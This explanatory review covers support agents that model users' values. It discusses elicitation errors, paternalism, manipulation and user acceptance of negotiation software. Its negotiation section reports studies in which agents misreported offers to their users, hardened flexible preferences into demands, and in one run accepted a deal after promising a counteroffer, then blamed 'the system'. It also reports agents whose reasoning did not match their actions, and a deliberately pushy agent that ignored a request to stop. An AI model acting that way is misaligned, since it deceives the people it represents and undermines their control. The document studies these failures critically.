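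An agent can also misread a user's values if it infers them only from behaviour. In *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents*, Berka, Balata and colleagues (2022) argue that people who already acted exactly in line with their values would not need support to behave differently. An agent that learned only from Bob's past commuting would conclude that he likes to drive.

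The user probably has more authority over some entries than others. Only the employee can say how much time at home matters to her compared with money, but which route has more traffic is a factual question, and someone else may know better than she does.

She may also judge a concrete choice more reliably than a list of abstract words. An agent could ask her whether she would take the low salary with days at home or the high salary without them. Her answer would reveal the reversed weights even if she had never thought about her values. If she can't answer that question either, she may have no settled priority, and the agent would be wrong to record one.

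### Errors that enter through the conversation

Berka and colleagues, a team from Prague, Delft, Leiden and Twente, studied how wrong entries get into a user model. They built a conversational agent for people with visual impairments, who differ greatly in how they travel. Some cross a street only at traffic lights, and others never cross where trams run. The agent asked each person how they got to places, where they needed help, and which values each action promoted or demoted. It then stored the answers in a tree like the one Tielman and colleagues use to derive norms.

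Seven people took part in the first study, which was in Czech. An experimenter typed in what they said, so speech recognition could not cause errors. Participants could name any value, and many had trouble with the concept of a value. One said that swimming promoted the presence of a friend, but probably meant that having a friend there made swimming better. Others named something negative, such as fear.

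Such answers could be harmful in the Delft method. If "fear" is listed as a value, an action that increases fear gets a positive number, so the agent may recommend a crossing because it frightens the user.

For the second study, with eight people, the researchers simplified the task and gave participants a tutorial. The agent asked about "routes" instead of "concretizations" of an action, covered only two trips, and offered seven values to choose from: comfort, health, independence, safety, socializing, time management and wealth. The average usability score rose from 38 to 60 out of 100, which is still marginal. Participants were less confused by the structure of the questions, but some still found values hard to understand.

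This time the participants spoke English to automatic speech recognition, which introduced further errors. It transcribed "on foot" as "on food", and "health" as "house" three times in a row. The agent accepted only the seven values on its fixed list, so "house" did not enter the user model. But a traveller with a different reason for choosing a route had to pick the nearest word on the list or say "no value".

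The agent repeated its understanding of each answer and asked whether it was correct. This caught some errors, but in several cases participants confirmed a misunderstanding and the agent stored it. Some had not noticed the mistake, and others did not want to bother correcting it. A user's "yes" is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, which is a problem for any agent that treats the user as the final authority.

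Berka and colleagues identified four levels of misunderstanding. Users misunderstood the model's structure, its concepts, or how to answer, and the agent misunderstood what users said. Confusion about something abstract often led to a more practical problem. For instance, one participant did not realise that each value had to be either positively or negatively affected, and tried to answer "both", which the agent could not process.

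Better speech recognition would remove some of these errors, but it would not help users who don't understand what a value is. The researchers expect confusion about concepts and structure to depend on the technology less than any other kind of error. Their evidence for the improvements is limited because both groups were small, many things changed between them at once, and the second group was not speaking its native language.

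### Showing users the model

Users might find more mistakes if they could see the whole model. Voorneveld (2023) tried this with 15 people in *The Accuracy of an Audio Interface Designed for Value Elicitation*, a Delft bachelor's thesis supervised by Jonker and Chen. In a spoken dialogue, participants answered questions about four everyday choices, such as drinking water or something sugary, and how each option affected values like health and enjoyment. They then answered again with a circumstance added, such as a party. Afterwards the experimenter drew the resulting trees, explained them, and let participants change any number.

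Half of the participants changed no more than one number across all four trees. The average was 3.6 changes, or 2.1 without one participant who made many. Participants made the most changes for eating at a restaurant with friends, 1.7 on average, compared with less than one for each of the other choices.

The low figures suggest that people could recognise their answers in the trees. They do not show that the trees were accurate, because participants were checking a model built from what they had said a few minutes earlier. Someone who had misjudged her own priorities would probably have approved a tree that contained the same mistake. Over half the participants also said the situations were so broad that they had to make assumptions to answer, and the trees did not record those assumptions.

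Other students tested four more interfaces with the same choices, and the average number of corrections ranged from 0.8 to 5.3. The groups were small and only partly overlapped, but the range suggests that the way an agent asks questions affects how well people recognise themselves in the result.

When an agent describes a user to someone else, the format of the description also matters. *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, Chen's doctoral thesis (2026), compared ways of presenting a user's conversations with an agent to professionals such as doctors. Summary lists were quicker to read than the original dialogues, which preserved the nuances, but they risked oversimplifying what the person had said. A list can therefore mislead a doctor about a patient's priorities even if every item on it is true.

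### False reports in negotiations

Negotiating in ordinary sentences gives language models more ways to misstate what their users want. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in seven bargaining games, such as selling a used car or dividing camping supplies. Across 11,200 runs, they compared negotiations in which both agents had only written instructions with negotiations in which one agent could also consult a user.

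Another language model played the user. This simulated user told the agent its preferences in a private conversation and had to approve the final deal. It could not see the messages between the two agents, so it depended on its own agent's account of them. In another variation, a passive user replied to everything with a fixed message such as "I'll leave it to you".

| Measure | No user | Passive user | Active user |
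|---|---|---|---|
| Payout compared with no user | | −0.3% | +13.7% |
| Runs with misbehaviour towards the user | Not possible | 8.6% | 14.3% |
| Runs with misbehaviour towards the other side | 2.6% | 3.7% | 5.5% |

Misreporting was the most common misbehaviour towards the user, occurring in 13.0 per cent of runs with an active user. An agent might say that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48, or leave out an important alternative. The rate ranged from 1.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46.0 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a particular agent's rate can be far from the average.

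An agent that misreports an offer can lead the user to approve a deal that goes against her values, even though the misreporting does not change the agent's picture of those values. Agents also misrepresented users' preferences directly. In one run, the user described a target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Agents turned a flexible preference into a fixed demand in 17.4 per cent of runs with a user and 2.9 per cent without one. Doing so made little difference to their payouts.

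Part of the increase over agents with no user follows by definition, because an agent without a user has nobody to misreport to. The comparison is also uneven because an agent with a user had to learn the preferences by asking, whereas the others had them in their instructions. The runs with a passive user are better evidence that a user's presence matters. The passive user contributed nothing that improved the deal, yet agents misbehaved towards it about 60 per cent as often as towards an active user. In one of these runs, the agent told the user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then said that "the system" had finalized the deal.

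Misbehaviour had almost no correlation with payout, so it wasn't a successful bargaining tactic. A user who judged her agent only by the contracts it negotiated would not notice the misbehaviour.

The users in this experiment were simulated and had definite preferences, and a language model identified the misbehaviour. Real people might ask more or fewer questions. None of the agents had a separate, explicit value model. Such a model could help prevent exaggerated demands, because a program could store targets and minimums separately and check each message against them before sending it. It would not stop an agent from misstating the employer's offer, so the user would still need to see the offer itself.

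### Naming a value without following it

An agent can also state its user's value correctly and then act on something else. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, observed this in agents that use websites on a person's behalf. They built copies of six kinds of site, including a shop and a restaurant guide, and had four agents, based on models from 2024 and 2025, carry out 14 tasks, such as buying headphones or choosing a café to work in.

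The instructions described a user called Sarah with one of six values (such as tradition or frugality), one of six more concrete preferences (such as vegan food), or neither. The researchers analysed 427 completed runs, comparing each agent's written reasoning with what it clicked on.

Naming a value in the instructions did influence the agents. They tended to choose organic products when the value was universalism, for instance, and family-owned businesses when it was tradition. Agents given the same instructions also followed more similar sequences of actions than agents given different ones.

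The agents' reasoning did not always match their actions, which the researchers call a *reasoning-action gap*. Sarah values tradition, so some agents wrote that they would look for a family-owned or long-established café, but they then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result.

Discount badges had a particularly strong effect. When frugal Sarah needed headphones, the agents consistently took the first pair with a badge and described it as the frugal choice, even when comparable headphones without a badge cost less. When its instructions included a value, GPT-4o averaged 2.6 steps in tasks with promotional badges and 5.9 in tasks without them. These were different tasks, but badges still shortened the search after the researchers controlled for task type.

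Agents given no instructions about values still favoured cheap and highly rated products. All the milk and headphones they chose were among the cheapest 40 per cent. Such an agent would in effect treat a user who had never mentioned money as if she valued frugality.

To judge these runs, the researchers had to decide which actions fit a value, and some of their decisions are debatable. They counted a shorter flight as a sign of universalism because of its lower emissions, but a traveller might choose it just to save time. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its click, so it is poor evidence that the agent has applied its user's values.

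An advantage of an explicit value model is that the agent can show the actual basis for its recommendation, which in the Delft method is a sum of scores. The scores can still be wrong. If a designer gave every discount badge a positive score for frugality, the agent would repeat the mistake with the headphones, although a user could find that score and change it.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not test this kind of agent, so their results can't show whether it would serve Sarah better. On a real website, it would still face the difficulty of finding out whether a café is family-owned before giving it points for tradition.

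## Paternalism: when support overrides what the user wants now

Even when an agent has an accurate record of its user's values, the user may not want to act on them that day. As an example, Chen's dissertation reproduces a conversation between an agent and another fictional John, a 55-year-old salesman with high blood pressure whose doctor has advised him to exercise. One day John tells the agent that he doesn't want to go to the gym. The agent replies that exercising more is his goal, asks why he won't go and offers to help. John says that he has no particular reason and that the agent can't help. When the agent insists that he should exercise, he tells it to stop bothering him. It tries twice more, arguing first that exercise is good for his health and then that he said he wanted to be healthy.

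Chen and her colleagues made the agent pushy on purpose and were not proposing it as a good design. But the agent's last argument is somewhat convincing, since people get a behaviour support agent because they expect to have days like this one.

### What counts as paternalism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one party acts paternalistically towards another when three conditions hold:

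- The act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- The other person has not consented to it.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

An agent can therefore be paternalistic even if it acts only to promote its user's own values. It can also be paternalistic without the user noticing, because users haven't consented to interference they don't know about.

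Threats, lies and withholding information that a person has a right to are clear cases of interference. A warning label on a cigarette packet and a single reminder about the gym are not interference. The later messages to John are harder to classify. He can still stay at home, but the agent overrides his decision to end the conversation. This is a small interference, but it would be larger if the agent did it every evening.

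Philosophers disagree about when paternalism is justified. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines soft paternalists as those who accept it only when the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and an onlooker doesn't speak his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist has to let him go, but a hard paternalist would sometimes still stop him.

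By the soft standard, John's agent may check that he hasn't forgotten the gym and that he understands why exercise matters for his blood pressure. Once he answers, it has no further grounds to interfere, unless something such as severe depression means his refusal is not fully voluntary.

Paternalists also disagree about whether to interfere with people's ends or only with their means. A weak paternalist would interfere only when people choose poor means to their own ends, for instance by making someone who prefers safety to convenience wear a seat belt. A strong paternalist would also interfere with the ends themselves, for instance by making a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if she prefers the wind in her hair to being safer. An agent that works from its user's values is meant to be paternalistic only in the weak sense.

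In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks whether a person is mistaken by a standard within her own outlook or by a wholly external one. John's agent appeals to an internal standard when it reminds him of what he said he wanted. "It's good for your health" could appeal to either. Ben-Moshe counts a person's "true" or "ideal" self as internal, which would be risky in software because an agent allowed to guess what John's ideal self wants could claim his agreement to almost anything.

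### Persuasion, manipulation and earlier promises

*Optimization of What?* (Sax, 2021) places manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion means openly offering a person reasons and leaving her to weigh them, while coercion means making the alternatives so unattractive that she can't reasonably refuse. In Sax's account, manipulators deliberately infiltrate someone's decision-making to serve their own ends, target characteristics they can exploit, such as an insecurity, and never announce the attempt.

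Sax's definition of manipulation excludes tricks meant for the target's own good, such as a parent's scheme to keep a child at home to do her homework. If John's agent exaggerated the danger of missing one workout, purely to get him moving, it would tell a paternalistic lie but not manipulate him in Sax's sense. Other philosophers use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics often call well-meant influences manipulative, and that there is little agreement about what the word covers.

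Holding someone to an aim he set himself differs from paternalism because he has consented to it. If John asks his agent on Sunday to argue with him on Monday, then when it argues, it is doing what he asked. The pension scheme Save More Tomorrow works similarly. Employees commit part of their future pay rises to their pensions, which they find easier than giving up money they already receive.

### The case for pressing the user

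Chen and colleagues (2023) give the main defence of support agents. A person's current desires can conflict with his long-term goals or values, and an agent can help him keep to his values anyway. If he chose the goal, pressing him serves what he finds important, and an agent that gave up at the first sign of reluctance would be little help when he most needed it.

This defence assumes that the goal is the user's own. In the study's scenarios, John's doctor recommends exercise, and the system suggests running on Mondays, cycling on Thursdays and home fitness on Saturdays. When he is too tired to run after a busy day, the agent tells him that he set this goal. He may have agreed to the schedule, but accepting a suggestion from software is a weaker commitment than setting the goal himself.

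Chen's dissertation acknowledges a related limitation, which is that the "goals" in her studies were often tasks, such as going to the gym, that served a larger purpose, and the studies didn't start by asking about that purpose. If John wants lower blood pressure, he can skip the gym without giving up that aim, especially if he goes for a long walk at the weekend. Even a weak paternalist would need to know John's purpose before judging that staying on the sofa is a poor way to achieve it.

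The user may also have changed his mind, and the agent can't tell from a single refusal. In the scenario where John is tired, the agent mentions his goal once and then accepts his answer. It can offer to move the run to the next day, and it asks whether this is a one-time exception or he wants a general rule against exercising when tired. That gives him a chance to change the plan, whereas in the gym conversation the agent treats every refusal as something to overcome.

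If the agent's model of a user's values is wrong, it may appeal to those values to hold the user to an aim they never had. For example, it might urge a man who cycles for the environment to get back on his bike for his health.

Errors like this support a standard objection to hard paternalism, that people are usually the best judges of their own good. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope counts it among the four strongest objections, along with the objection that people develop by making their own choices. The first seems especially strong against a support agent, which has only a small record of the user's life. The second implies that someone who obeys reminders for years might get fit without learning to organise his own week.

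John's conflict may also be between two of his values, rather than between a value and a mere desire. Schwartz's ten values include hedonism, which an evening on the sofa may serve. His earlier choice doesn't automatically have more authority than his current one, since people also set goals in unusual moods, for example in the first week of January.

### What earlier consent covers

The defence of pressing John depends on how much he agreed to. He could have accepted reminders but not arguments, or accepted arguments without agreeing that they should continue after he says stop.

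Some philosophers justify paternalism by what people *would* agree to, given suitable knowledge and motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of compulsory seat belts. People know that they tend to undervalue future benefits, so they might reasonably agree to a rule that corrects for this. Lawmakers can't ask every driver, but a personal agent could ask its one user at the start how often he wants it to try again, for which goals, and how he wants to be able to call it off. It would then need to guess much less about what he would agree to.

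Even with explicit consent, it can be unclear whether the agent should obey when the user says "stop". If John asked to be pushed on days when he resists, he has already told the agent to expect this. An agent that always obeys would break the arrangement, but John would have no way out if it never did. A sensible compromise would be for the agent to end the conversation at once and ask the next day whether he still wants the arrangement. He would keep control of his evening, though he might miss a workout.

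### Whose idea of health?

A user who agrees to become healthier may still disagree with her agent about what "healthier" means. Chen argues in her dissertation that health is a value-laden concept, shaped by culture, politics and moral assumptions. Many cultures associate thinness with discipline and fatness with laziness. Critics use "healthism" for the ideology of treating health as a supreme moral value and blaming people who fall short of it. A user may reject a weight-loss goal because she finds it psychologically harmful or socially oppressive. If her agent treats this as a lapse, its support can feel coercive.

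Sax describes a commercial reason for stretching the concept of health. Popular health apps often merge health with "wellness", which can cover nearly anything that makes a person feel good, so the apps can present many products as healthy. At the time of his study, the blog in the calorie counter MyFitnessPal took up around 80 per cent of the home screen. It presented music playlists, headphones and alarm clocks as relevant to users' health.

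An explicit value model gives the user some protection, because she can say which actions promote her health. But the designer still has influence if they choose the actions and the default numbers. A user who enters "health" because she wants to manage her diabetes may find that the agent also counts every kilogram she loses as a success.

### Calling the doctor, sharing data and blocking a use

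The Delft papers mention three other cases in which an agent might act on its own judgement, but only briefly, so some entries in this table are inferences.

| What the agent does | Who decides | What the user can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps urging John to go to the gym | The agent, which ignores his request to stop | He can ignore it or uninstall it |
| Calls the doctor about missed medicine | The agent, using a judgement about which medicines are crucial | He can explain himself, but the doctor already knows |
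| Gives medical data to a helper after an accident | The agent, against a privacy norm | Nothing that the helper has already read |
| Blocks a use that breaks a higher moral norm | Whoever set that norm | Nothing, unless he has authority to change the norm |

Tielman and colleagues present the call to the doctor as something a user would ideally want if he forgot a crucial medicine. The call then helps him do what he meant to do. But he may have skipped the pill on purpose, perhaps because of side effects, and in that case the call would override his decision and reveal it to the doctor. An agent that monitors his pillbox would detect the same missed dose in both cases.

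The bridge example suggests that the agent should ask him first. If he doesn't answer, how long the agent can wait depends on the medicine, so he and his doctor should decide that beforehand. The norms that the 2018 method derives concern only the user's own behaviour, so an obligation to take the medicine doesn't give the agent permission to tell anyone that he missed it.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2015) suggest that after an accident, an agent could release its user's medical data to a potential helper who has no medical certificate, because breaking the privacy norm would serve a higher value. If the user is unconscious, the agent isn't overriding anything she says now, and most people would probably agree to the exception. If she is awake, it can ask her. The agent also has to recognise a real accident and a real helper, since a false alarm could give a stranger her medical history.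 It could limit the harm by releasing only what the helper needs, such as details of a serious allergy.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues would also let an agent prevent its owner, or people around the owner, from using it unethically. Stopping a school from using the location fence to trace truants wouldn't be paternalism towards the school, because the purpose is to protect the child. An agent would be paternalistic if it stopped an adult from counting her own calories because she seemed to be becoming obsessed.

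Blocking a user conflicts with another of the paper's proposals, which is to let authorised people change an agent's norms while it is running. A block works only if the person it restrains can't remove it, so someone else has to control the highest norms. The paper calls for rigorously defined ethical boundaries but acknowledges that they depend on context and are hard to define in advance. The researchers doubt that anyone will solve these problems completely. They ask how a system could settle a philosophical question under pressure if people can't settle it while relaxing on the couch.

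### The Delft position on wants and needs

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that what users want at a particular moment may differ from what they need for their goals, and call the choice between the two a moral challenge. They leave the user and agent to work out the appropriate support in conversation, and they held focus groups to find out how users would like to have that conversation.

They can't use their definition of misalignment to decide whether the agent should press John to exercise. They apply the term when support does not match "either" the user's wants or his needs. If this means that it matches neither, the pushy agent is not misaligned, since it serves John's need to exercise. If one mismatch is enough, pressing him is misaligned with what he wants and giving in may be misaligned with what he needs, so the agent could be at fault either way. They classify the gym conversation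 as misaligned, which fits the second reading.

They do recommend that the agent know when to begin and end a conversation, so that the user stays in control. One focus-group participant said they would uninstall an agent that carried on after a clear request to stop. But the paper's outline of a conversation lets the agent try to persuade the user and stop when it thinks it should, for example because more persuasion would annoy him. An agent following that outline would have less reason to stop if John were unusually patient. For John to have control, his request to stop must be enough to end the attempt.

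In one scenario, John plans to have pizza, cake and beer on his birthday, and the agent offers to adjust his diet on the days around it. The researchers also asked the focus groups to consider a version in which he has severe diabetes and the meal could be very dangerous. The danger is a strong reason for the agent to make sure he understands the risk, even if he finds the warning unwelcome. It is less clear that the danger would justify anything more, such as telling his family. The paper leaves open how an agent can help without being "too paternalistic or pushy".

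### When the user wants something harmful

The 2023 paper sets aside whether a user's wishes are morally right. Chen returns to the question in the ethical reflection that closes her 2026 dissertation, under the heading "When support becomes 'bad'". A user might ask for help with exercising to a dangerous extent, manipulating other people or skipping medication against medical advice. An agent that complied would be acting consistently with its user model but would still do harm. Chen compares this to King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold.

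She lists refusal, gentle redirection and escalation to a human expert as possible responses. They differ in how much control they leave the user. An agent that openly refuses to plan a dangerous training schedule hardly interferes with the user's liberty, because he can still write his own. Redirection also leaves him free, but it becomes deceptive if the agent hides what it is doing. Escalation brings in another person, which the user can't undo.

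Chen doesn't specify when an agent should choose each response. She says an agent must recognise ethical red lines, and that designers should judge its behaviour by human flourishing, fairness and the long-term good of society as well as by the user's wishes. This standard is much broader than the user's own values and would give considerable power to whoever interprets it.

In her discussion of health, however, she writes that patients sometimes reject clinical guidelines for legitimate personal reasons, such as religious beliefs or emotional well-being, and that supporting a user may then mean helping him explain and defend his position. Skipping medication against medical advice could fit either description, so a simple list of forbidden requests won't work. The agent would have to ask why he wants to stop and whether he knows the risk. If he does, helping him prepare for a frank conversation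 with his doctor seems better than arranging his reminders around the missed doses or reporting him.

### Can open conversation prevent manipulation?

All these cases assume that the agent is trying to benefit its user. Sax argues that popular for-profit health apps aim first to keep users engaged. Whether a company earns money from advertising, subscriptions, purchases or data, it needs active users. Google's analytics service for developers could track 500 distinct events within an app, and companies can experiment continually to find out what brings people back.

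One of Sax's examples is the meditation app Headspace, which in 2018 advertised for an analyst to identify "key levers" for user growth, retention and revenue. He acknowledges that a job advertisement suggests how a company works but doesn't prove it. He doesn't object to profit as such, but thinks an app becomes manipulative when it also looks for users' exploitable characteristics and hides what it is doing.

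Helpful personalization uses much the same information. An app that has learned when a user feels insecure about her health can encourage her at that moment or sell her a subscription. Even trying to keep her engaged might help her if she needs a push to continue. John couldn't tell from the messages alone whether his agent was being paternalistic or was designed to raise its maker's usage figures.

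Chen and colleagues cite Sax's argument and suggest that alignment dialogues, conversations in which user and agent find a mismatch and correct it, may reduce the risk. An agent that asks John for his reasons and explains its advice in terms of his goals and values engages with his decision openly. He can disagree with the explanation and has some control over what he reveals.

How much this helps depends partly on whether manipulation has to be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum think it does, because people who know about an influence can take it into account when they decide. If they are right, a full explanation ends the manipulation. Sax disagrees. He imagines a Headspace user who knows the app's techniques because she once worked in the company's data science department, and argues that the app could still manipulate her. By the same reasoning, an agent could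 explain its advice truthfully and still manipulate John by giving it when he is least able to resist.

Conversation also gives the agent more to exploit. When John explains why he missed the gym, he may reveal worries that his step count would not show. Chen and colleagues warn that persuasive technology can take advantage of emotional moments. In her dissertation, Chen suggests that future agents could detect a user's emotional state and adapt the conversation to make it more effective and engaging. That could make an agent kinder to a tired user, but a company optimising for engagement would want the same capability.

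The agent would therefore have to be open about its methods and its maker's interests. It might tell John that it is asking now because he usually agrees before dinner, and that its maker earns more if he keeps using the app. This needn't make the support less effective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well when people learned that someone had chosen it for its effect. John should also be able to tell the agent to stop using what it has learned about his evenings.

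## Whether people accepted these agents

Even an agent that respects its user's choices can't help someone who doesn't want to use it. Researchers call willingness to use a system "acceptance", but the word covers several things. An employee might find the Pocket Negotiator useful but think it improper to consult it in front of her boss. She might intend to use it and never open it, or she might open it every day and ignore half of its suggestions. Even if she likes its advice, she may refuse to let it send an offer without asking her.

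These differences matter in practice. Vetschera and co-workers reported in 2006 that 80 per cent of the people using a web-based negotiation support system would use it to prepare and practise, but only 61 per cent would use it in an actual negotiation. Around 2010 the Pocket Negotiator team in Delft tried to find out why, before building a system of their own. They had no software to show, so they filmed five short scenarios:

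- Martin, a job applicant, prepares on the train to his interview.
- Bianca renegotiates her contract with her boss. She follows the software's advice in secret and tells him that she is using the device to take notes.
- Mary bargains over a house by telephone, with the software open on her laptop.
- A couple at home enter their wishes for a house separately, and the software shows them where they disagree.
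- A couple buying a car tell the dealer that they are using the software.

### What experts and teenagers thought

Twelve negotiation experts, including trainers, lawyers, a judge, personnel staff and union representatives, watched the films in three groups. They all considered preparation useful, though some said software should offer more than a book on negotiating. They suggested letting users practise against a program that asks the questions an employer would ask.

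Most of the experts opposed using the software face to face. An applicant reading advice on a screen can't give her full attention to the employer, who is judging how she presents herself. The experts also leaned towards giving general tips rather than specific advice, and towards helping users understand the bidding rather than telling them what to offer next. This was partly because specific advice is often wrong if the software can't sense the mood in the room. Some thought beginners would still need specific advice.

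The experts thought it better to ask users about their core concerns than to ask for exact figures, which agrees with the Delft group's decision to start from interests. In response to the film about the couple, several experts feared that a list of clashing wishes would start an argument, and thought it more important for the partners to discuss the values behind those wishes. That supports paying attention to values, but the experts wanted the couple to have this conversation with each other, and software could only prompt it.

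The team then showed the films to 20 high-school students aged 16 to 18, expecting people who had grown up with mobile phones to be more relaxed about such a device. But the students were very critical. Some found it strange and unsocial to use the device with one's boss. Others didn't mind secret use as long as the boss never noticed, and the students thought it would be fine if everybody had one. They wanted users to stay independent of the advice, but saw some value in the software for practice and for organising information.

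### Two models and a survey

To measure acceptance in a larger group, the team combined two established models. The *theory of planned behaviour*, by the psychologist Icek Ajzen, explains people's actions by their intentions, and their intentions by three things:

- their attitude, meaning whether they feel positively about the action;
- the *subjective norm*, meaning whether they believe that people who matter to them think they should do it;
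- perceived control, meaning how easy or difficult they expect it to be.

Fred Davis's *technology acceptance model* predicts whether people will use a system from how useful and how easy to use they find it. The Delft team left out ease of use, which people cannot judge from a film. They added people's attitude to negotiating and how socially acceptable it was to use the software in each scenario, both in the respondent's own view and in her guess at the opponent's view.

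The researchers recruited participants through personal networks and online forums. Of the 178 people who started the questionnaire, 120 finished it. They came from 18 countries, and their average age was 32. Some watched the films, and others saw pictures with a written explanation. They rated their agreement with statements about each scenario from 1 to 7.

| Scenario | Acceptability | What predicted intention to use it, besides the subjective norm |
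|---|---|---|
| Preparing on the train | One of the two highest | Perceived control, then social acceptability |
| On the telephone | One of the two highest | Perceived control |
| Couple preparing at home | Acceptable, but closer to neutral | Perceived control |
| Openly at the car dealer's | Acceptable, but closer to neutral | Nothing else |
| Secretly in front of the boss | 3.06, well below the midpoint of 4 | Social acceptability, then perceived control |

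Respondents called Bianca's behaviour impolite, dishonest or embarrassing. One wrote that using the device face to face would make you "look like you cannot think for yourself". They cared less about the car dealer's opinion, and one commented, "I like the secret weapon!"

The scene with the boss combined secrecy, a lie, a meeting in person and a relationship that had to last, so it is hard to say exactly what people disliked about it. They accepted the telephone scenario, which was also secret. Bianca might have scored closer to the couple at the car dealer's if she had put the device on the table and explained it.

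In all five scenarios, the subjective norm predicted intention most strongly. In the car dealer scenario, it was the only factor left in the statistical model, with a coefficient of 0.58, so it accounted for about a third of the variation in intention. The researchers found this surprising and suggested connecting users to friends with the same software, since respondents said they already asked people close to them for advice before important negotiations.

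However, the analysis gave the subjective norm two advantages. The team did not include usefulness among the factors it used to predict intention. Respondents also answered the questions about people who matter to them once for each scenario, but answered those about perceived control only once, at the end. An answer about the car dealer scenario will naturally match someone's intentions in that scenario more closely than an answer about negotiation software in general. The survey is good evidence that other people's opinions matter, but weaker evidence that they matter more than usefulness.

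The team had also expected people who dislike negotiating, or think they are bad at it, to be especially interested in support. The survey did not confirm this, which was bad news for a project meant to help inexperienced negotiators.

All these answers are predictions by people who had never used the software. The sample was also unusual, since 102 of the 120 respondents had a university degree. The study long predates today's assistants, and consulting a phone during a meeting probably seems less odd now than in 2010, so the score of 3.06 may no longer hold.

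The survey is even less informative about personal values. In the films, Martin looks up salaries, Mary gets advice on how to open the bidding, and the couple enter their preferences for a house. Nobody asked the respondents whether they would let a device store what matters to them in life. People might welcome advice based on such a record because it would fit them better, or they might dislike it because the record is intimate. Many participants in other Delft studies also found questions about values difficult. Bianca's secrecy would presumably have bothered people just as much if her software had stored only salary figures.

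### How the other side reacts

Respondents in Delft could only guess what an opponent would think of the software. Recent experiments have measured such reactions, and the worry about looking incapable is justified. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. People who use AI at work expect others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and others do see them that way. The effect extends to how people assess job candidates, which is close to Martin's situation.

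According to the Fuqua School of Business's *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a summary from the researchers' own university, people judge AI users more harshly than those who ask a colleague for help or use other software. Being judged this way can lead employees to hide their use of AI, as Bianca did.

Being seen as AI can also cost a negotiator money. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play a game in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, the players had to divide 12 points, and any two could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although all the players were people.

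In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less per round. They were part of slightly fewer deals (83.5 per cent against 88.2 per cent), but most of the gap came from getting smaller shares in the deals they joined. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, their first offers already differed, averaging 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

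In some groups, the instructions described the AI as acting for a person instead of for itself. This hardly changed the gap, which was £0.148 per round compared with £0.160. An employee whose agent negotiates under its own name might therefore get a worse contract even if the agent has her values exactly right. However, the game was simple and played among strangers, and Godazgar and colleagues studied opponents who appeared to be AI, not people taking advice from it. A Pocket Negotiator user makes her own offers, so she might avoid this disadvantage.

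She could also avoid it by hiding the software. Respondents in Delft accepted hidden use on the phone, but not in a meeting with one's boss. The students had perhaps found the only comfortable solution for such meetings, which is for everyone to have the software.

### Taking advice or handing over

The Delft experts preferred software that leaves the decisions to the user, and people who have tried both that and software that decides for them tend to agree. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people bargain in groups of three, trading coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An *advisor* suggested a move that the player could change, much as the Pocket Negotiator does. A *coach* commented on a move the player had drafted. A *delegate* made the move itself,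 and the player could not stop it. Players decided turn by turn whether to use the help, and afterwards said which kind they would choose for another game.

| Kind of help | Would choose it | Used it for at least one offer | Share of offers made with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44.0% | 72.0% | 54.9% |
| Coach | 15.2% | 61.7% | 43.4% |
| Delegate | 19.3% | 64.6% | 48.5% |
| None of them | 21.4% | | |

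People who chose the advisor often mentioned control. Fewer than one in five named the delegate as their favourite, but nearly two thirds let it make at least one offer when it was the only help available. A questionnaire about preferences would have underestimated how many people were willing to let the delegate make an offer.

Groups with the delegate also did better than groups in an earlier experiment without AI. They scored 0.084 above the earlier groups' average of 0.537, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gain for the group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Groups with the advisor did about as well as people without help. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to players who ignored good suggestions or made them more cautious. The students who tested the Pocket Negotiator's bidding advice didn't follow it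 consistently either.

Some caution from the players was reasonable, because they had no information that the model bargained better than people do. The experimenters had also fixed what each chip was worth to each player, so the delegate couldn't be wrong about what its user wanted. The results therefore don't show that people should simply hand negotiations over to an agent. In a job negotiation, an agent could have a mistaken model of the employee's values, and her changes to its suggestions might be the only thing that corrects it.

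In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded goods for 69 of the company's employees. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then bargained with one another without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. Most employees said they would do it again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

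These volunteers from an AI company had little to lose, since they were spending 100 dollars from their employer on things with a median price of 12 dollars. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The choice matched his taste, but the agent lacked the information that he already had one, and he would have noticed the problem at once if it had asked him.

Satisfaction was also a poor measure of how well the agents had done. In parallel test runs, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same items for an average of $3.64 more, but people rated the deals as equally fair. Of the 28 participants who had the stronger model in one run and the weaker in another, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. So a user can be satisfied with an agent that represents her badly, particularly if she never sees how another agent would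 have done.

### Which tasks people hand over

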